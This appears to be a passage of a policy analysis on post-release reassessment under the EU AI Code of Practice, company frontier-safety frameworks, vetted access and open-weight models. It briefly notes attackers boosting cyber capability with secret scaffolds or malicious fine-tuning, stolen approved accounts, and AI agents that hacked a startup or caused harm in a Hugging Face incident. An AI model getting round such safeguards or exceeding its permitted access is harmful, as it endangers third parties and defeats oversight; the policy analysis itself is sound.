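The Code requires a full assessment before release, and another if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter tests at points it sets in advance, which it may define by time, training compute, inference budget or user access.

The table applies these rules to some changes that earlier sections described, assuming that each is large enough to undermine the safety case.

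| Change after release | What the Code requires | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The developer adds tools or raises the token limit | A new full assessment | Before customers get the change |
| The developer trains the model further | A new full assessment | Before customers get the new version |
| Another company builds the model into a much stronger system | A new full assessment | A reasonable time after the developer finds out |
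| A similar model causes a serious incident or a near miss | A new full assessment | A reasonable time after the developer finds out |
| An attacker builds a better scaffold in secret | Nothing specific until the developer finds out | None |

The rule in the first row is a large improvement on rules that test a model only once. No model had finished AISI's corporate range with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a developer that raised its product's limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens might turn a reassuring result into a worrying one without changing the model.

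Secret scaffolds are harder to deal with. Developers have to monitor how people use their models, and the Code suggests watching software repositories and public forums. The Code also requires an updated report on the most capable models every six months. But a developer can skip that update if the model's capabilities, tendencies, and access to tools and computing haven't changed. It could claim this exemption even if attackers' methods had improved. However, the developer has to reassess once it learns of better methods that make its assessment materially inaccurate.

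The Code also relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. The new model must score no higher than the older one on lightweight benchmarks, and the developer must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. These scores are weak evidence because a scaffold can help one model much more than another. If the older model reached the market before the Code existed, it also need not have gone through the Code's full assessment.

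### The companies' own frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve AI developers with published policies on severe risks. The research organisation GovAI writes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that these policies served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the EU.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced version 2 of the company's framework, which has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and requires safeguards for "covered systems" that reach either level. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical for cybersecurity if, with little or no human guidance, it can either discover unknown flaws in secure systems or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets.

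OpenAI applies this level to models, but test results also depend on the scaffold and budget. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for its model Astra, and it paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It confirmed the level in September. Acting before confirmation makes sense if a test score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

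According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, but it doesn't appear to have published a replacement by early December. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a newer process in which a model needs one safety review to move from research to use by OpenAI's staff and another before release to customers. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether all the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. The same model could therefore pass the review for work in a sealed sandbox and fail the one for work on staff computers. In direct response to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI also now trains its leading models without live internet access.

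Among OpenAI's published rules, this process comes closest to judging the whole system. But OpenAI sets the standard and decides whether it has met it, subject to oversight by a committee of its foundation's board.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in 2023 with a list of capability levels and the safeguards each one required. GovAI notes that the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that promise in its original form. Anthropic (2026) said the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), which took effect on 8 July, centers on a safety roadmap and Risk Reports and sets rules for outside review of the reports.

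A risk report can cover safeguards and patterns of use as well as test scores, so it suits systems better than a list of capability levels does. It also depends more on the company's judgement. Anthropic had revised the policy four times in less than five months. Frequent revision lets the company respond quickly to new evidence, but it also means that a requirement may not last.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Google DeepMind says it looks for these levels throughout a model's life, including after release. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes several of this version's changes but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

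The EU Code's main advantage over these policies is that it lists extra tools and larger inference budgets as reasons to reassess a model, and a regulator can ask whether the developer reassessed it. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit the EU Code and California's law on advanced AI (OpenAI, 2026).

### Different safeguards for vetted users

A developer can also limit risk by controlling who gets a model. The Code gives vetted access as an example of a safety measure, with wider access later if monitoring supports it. Anthropic took this approach when it limited Mythos Preview to members of Project Glasswing. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme offers approved security professionals models with fewer restrictions. According to a headline in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, OpenAI made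 GPT-5.6-cyber less restricted for trusted researchers.

A defender and a criminal may send the same request, and training a model to refuse can't solve that problem. Vetted access programmes address it by having the developer check the person instead of guessing the purpose of every request.

Vetting has its own weaknesses. A small company may find it harder to qualify than a large one, even if it needs the help more. Attackers can also steal an approved user's account, much as the ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's. But the criminal who sought access to an unreleased Claude model never got it, so restrictions can stop at least some attackers.

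An honest user with a less restricted model can also cause harm by accident, as OpenAI's testers did in the Hugging Face incident. So even vetted users need limits on which networks and passwords their agents can access.

Under the Code, versions of a model with different tools or safeguards count as one model. The developer's risk assessment has to cover the most advanced versions, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use, so testing only the public version isn't enough.

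### Why access limits fail for open-weight models

Developers can't limit access to an open-weight model after release, because anyone with the file can run and retrain it without an account. If a model's risk becomes unacceptable, the Code's options include changing the licence and withdrawing or recalling the model. But a criminal can ignore a licence, and a recall doesn't delete the copies people already have.

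The Code's requirements for protecting a model's parameters from theft end when the developer publishes them. Before then, the developer has to choose safeguards that suit its release plans and can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. This requirement and the duty to match attackers' elicitation abilities give developers a strong reason to try malicious fine-tuning before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If someone publishes a much better scaffold after release, the developer can do little more than reassess the model and report that the risk has risen.

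The Code exempts a model from its security requirements if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model, which anyone can download. This is presumably because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one that is already free. But which model is more capable may depend on the scaffold, so a developer that relies on this exemption should compare the two in more than one scaffold.

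### Who should carry the duty

The case for rules on models is largely practical. The EU chapter is meant for a small group of companies, which a regulator can supervise much more easily than the thousands of businesses that build on their models. Only the developer can change the training before release, and it usually has the best access to a version without safeguards. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can also monitor customers and cut them off.

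The case for rules on systems is that the people who build and deploy agents choose the tools and permissions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety is mostly not a property of the model, which supports this case, although they are writing about where defences work and don't propose a legal duty. A model's developer can't know that a customer has left an administrator's password in a folder the customer's agent can read. The customer can move the password, block the agent's internet access or require a person to approve certain commands. Cullen's reply, that some protections belong in the model and others around it, supports dividing the duties.

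The AI Act does divide them in some areas. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) describes a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent. A company may not supply a system for that purpose, or one that lacks adequate safeguards if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result "without significant technical modification". The ability to make such images doesn't by itself break the rule. An organisation that uses a system breaks the rule only if it makes such images with it.

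A similar rule for cyberattacks would be based on the system and its safeguards instead of a capability score. It would also need to define "significant technical modification" clearly. Typing a request into a chat window clearly isn't one, and retraining the model probably is. Connecting the model to a free attack framework takes little effort but can change the results as much as retraining does, so the rule would have to specify whether this counts.

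For now, the EU's duties on the most advanced models are further along than many of its duties on systems. Legal 500 reports that the requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those used in recruitment and critical infrastructure, will start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Those requirements could make a power company more careful about an agent it installs, but they won't restrain a criminal who combines an open-weight model with public attack tools. In that case, the main company left to regulate is the model's publisher, and the model may be well below the compute threshold.
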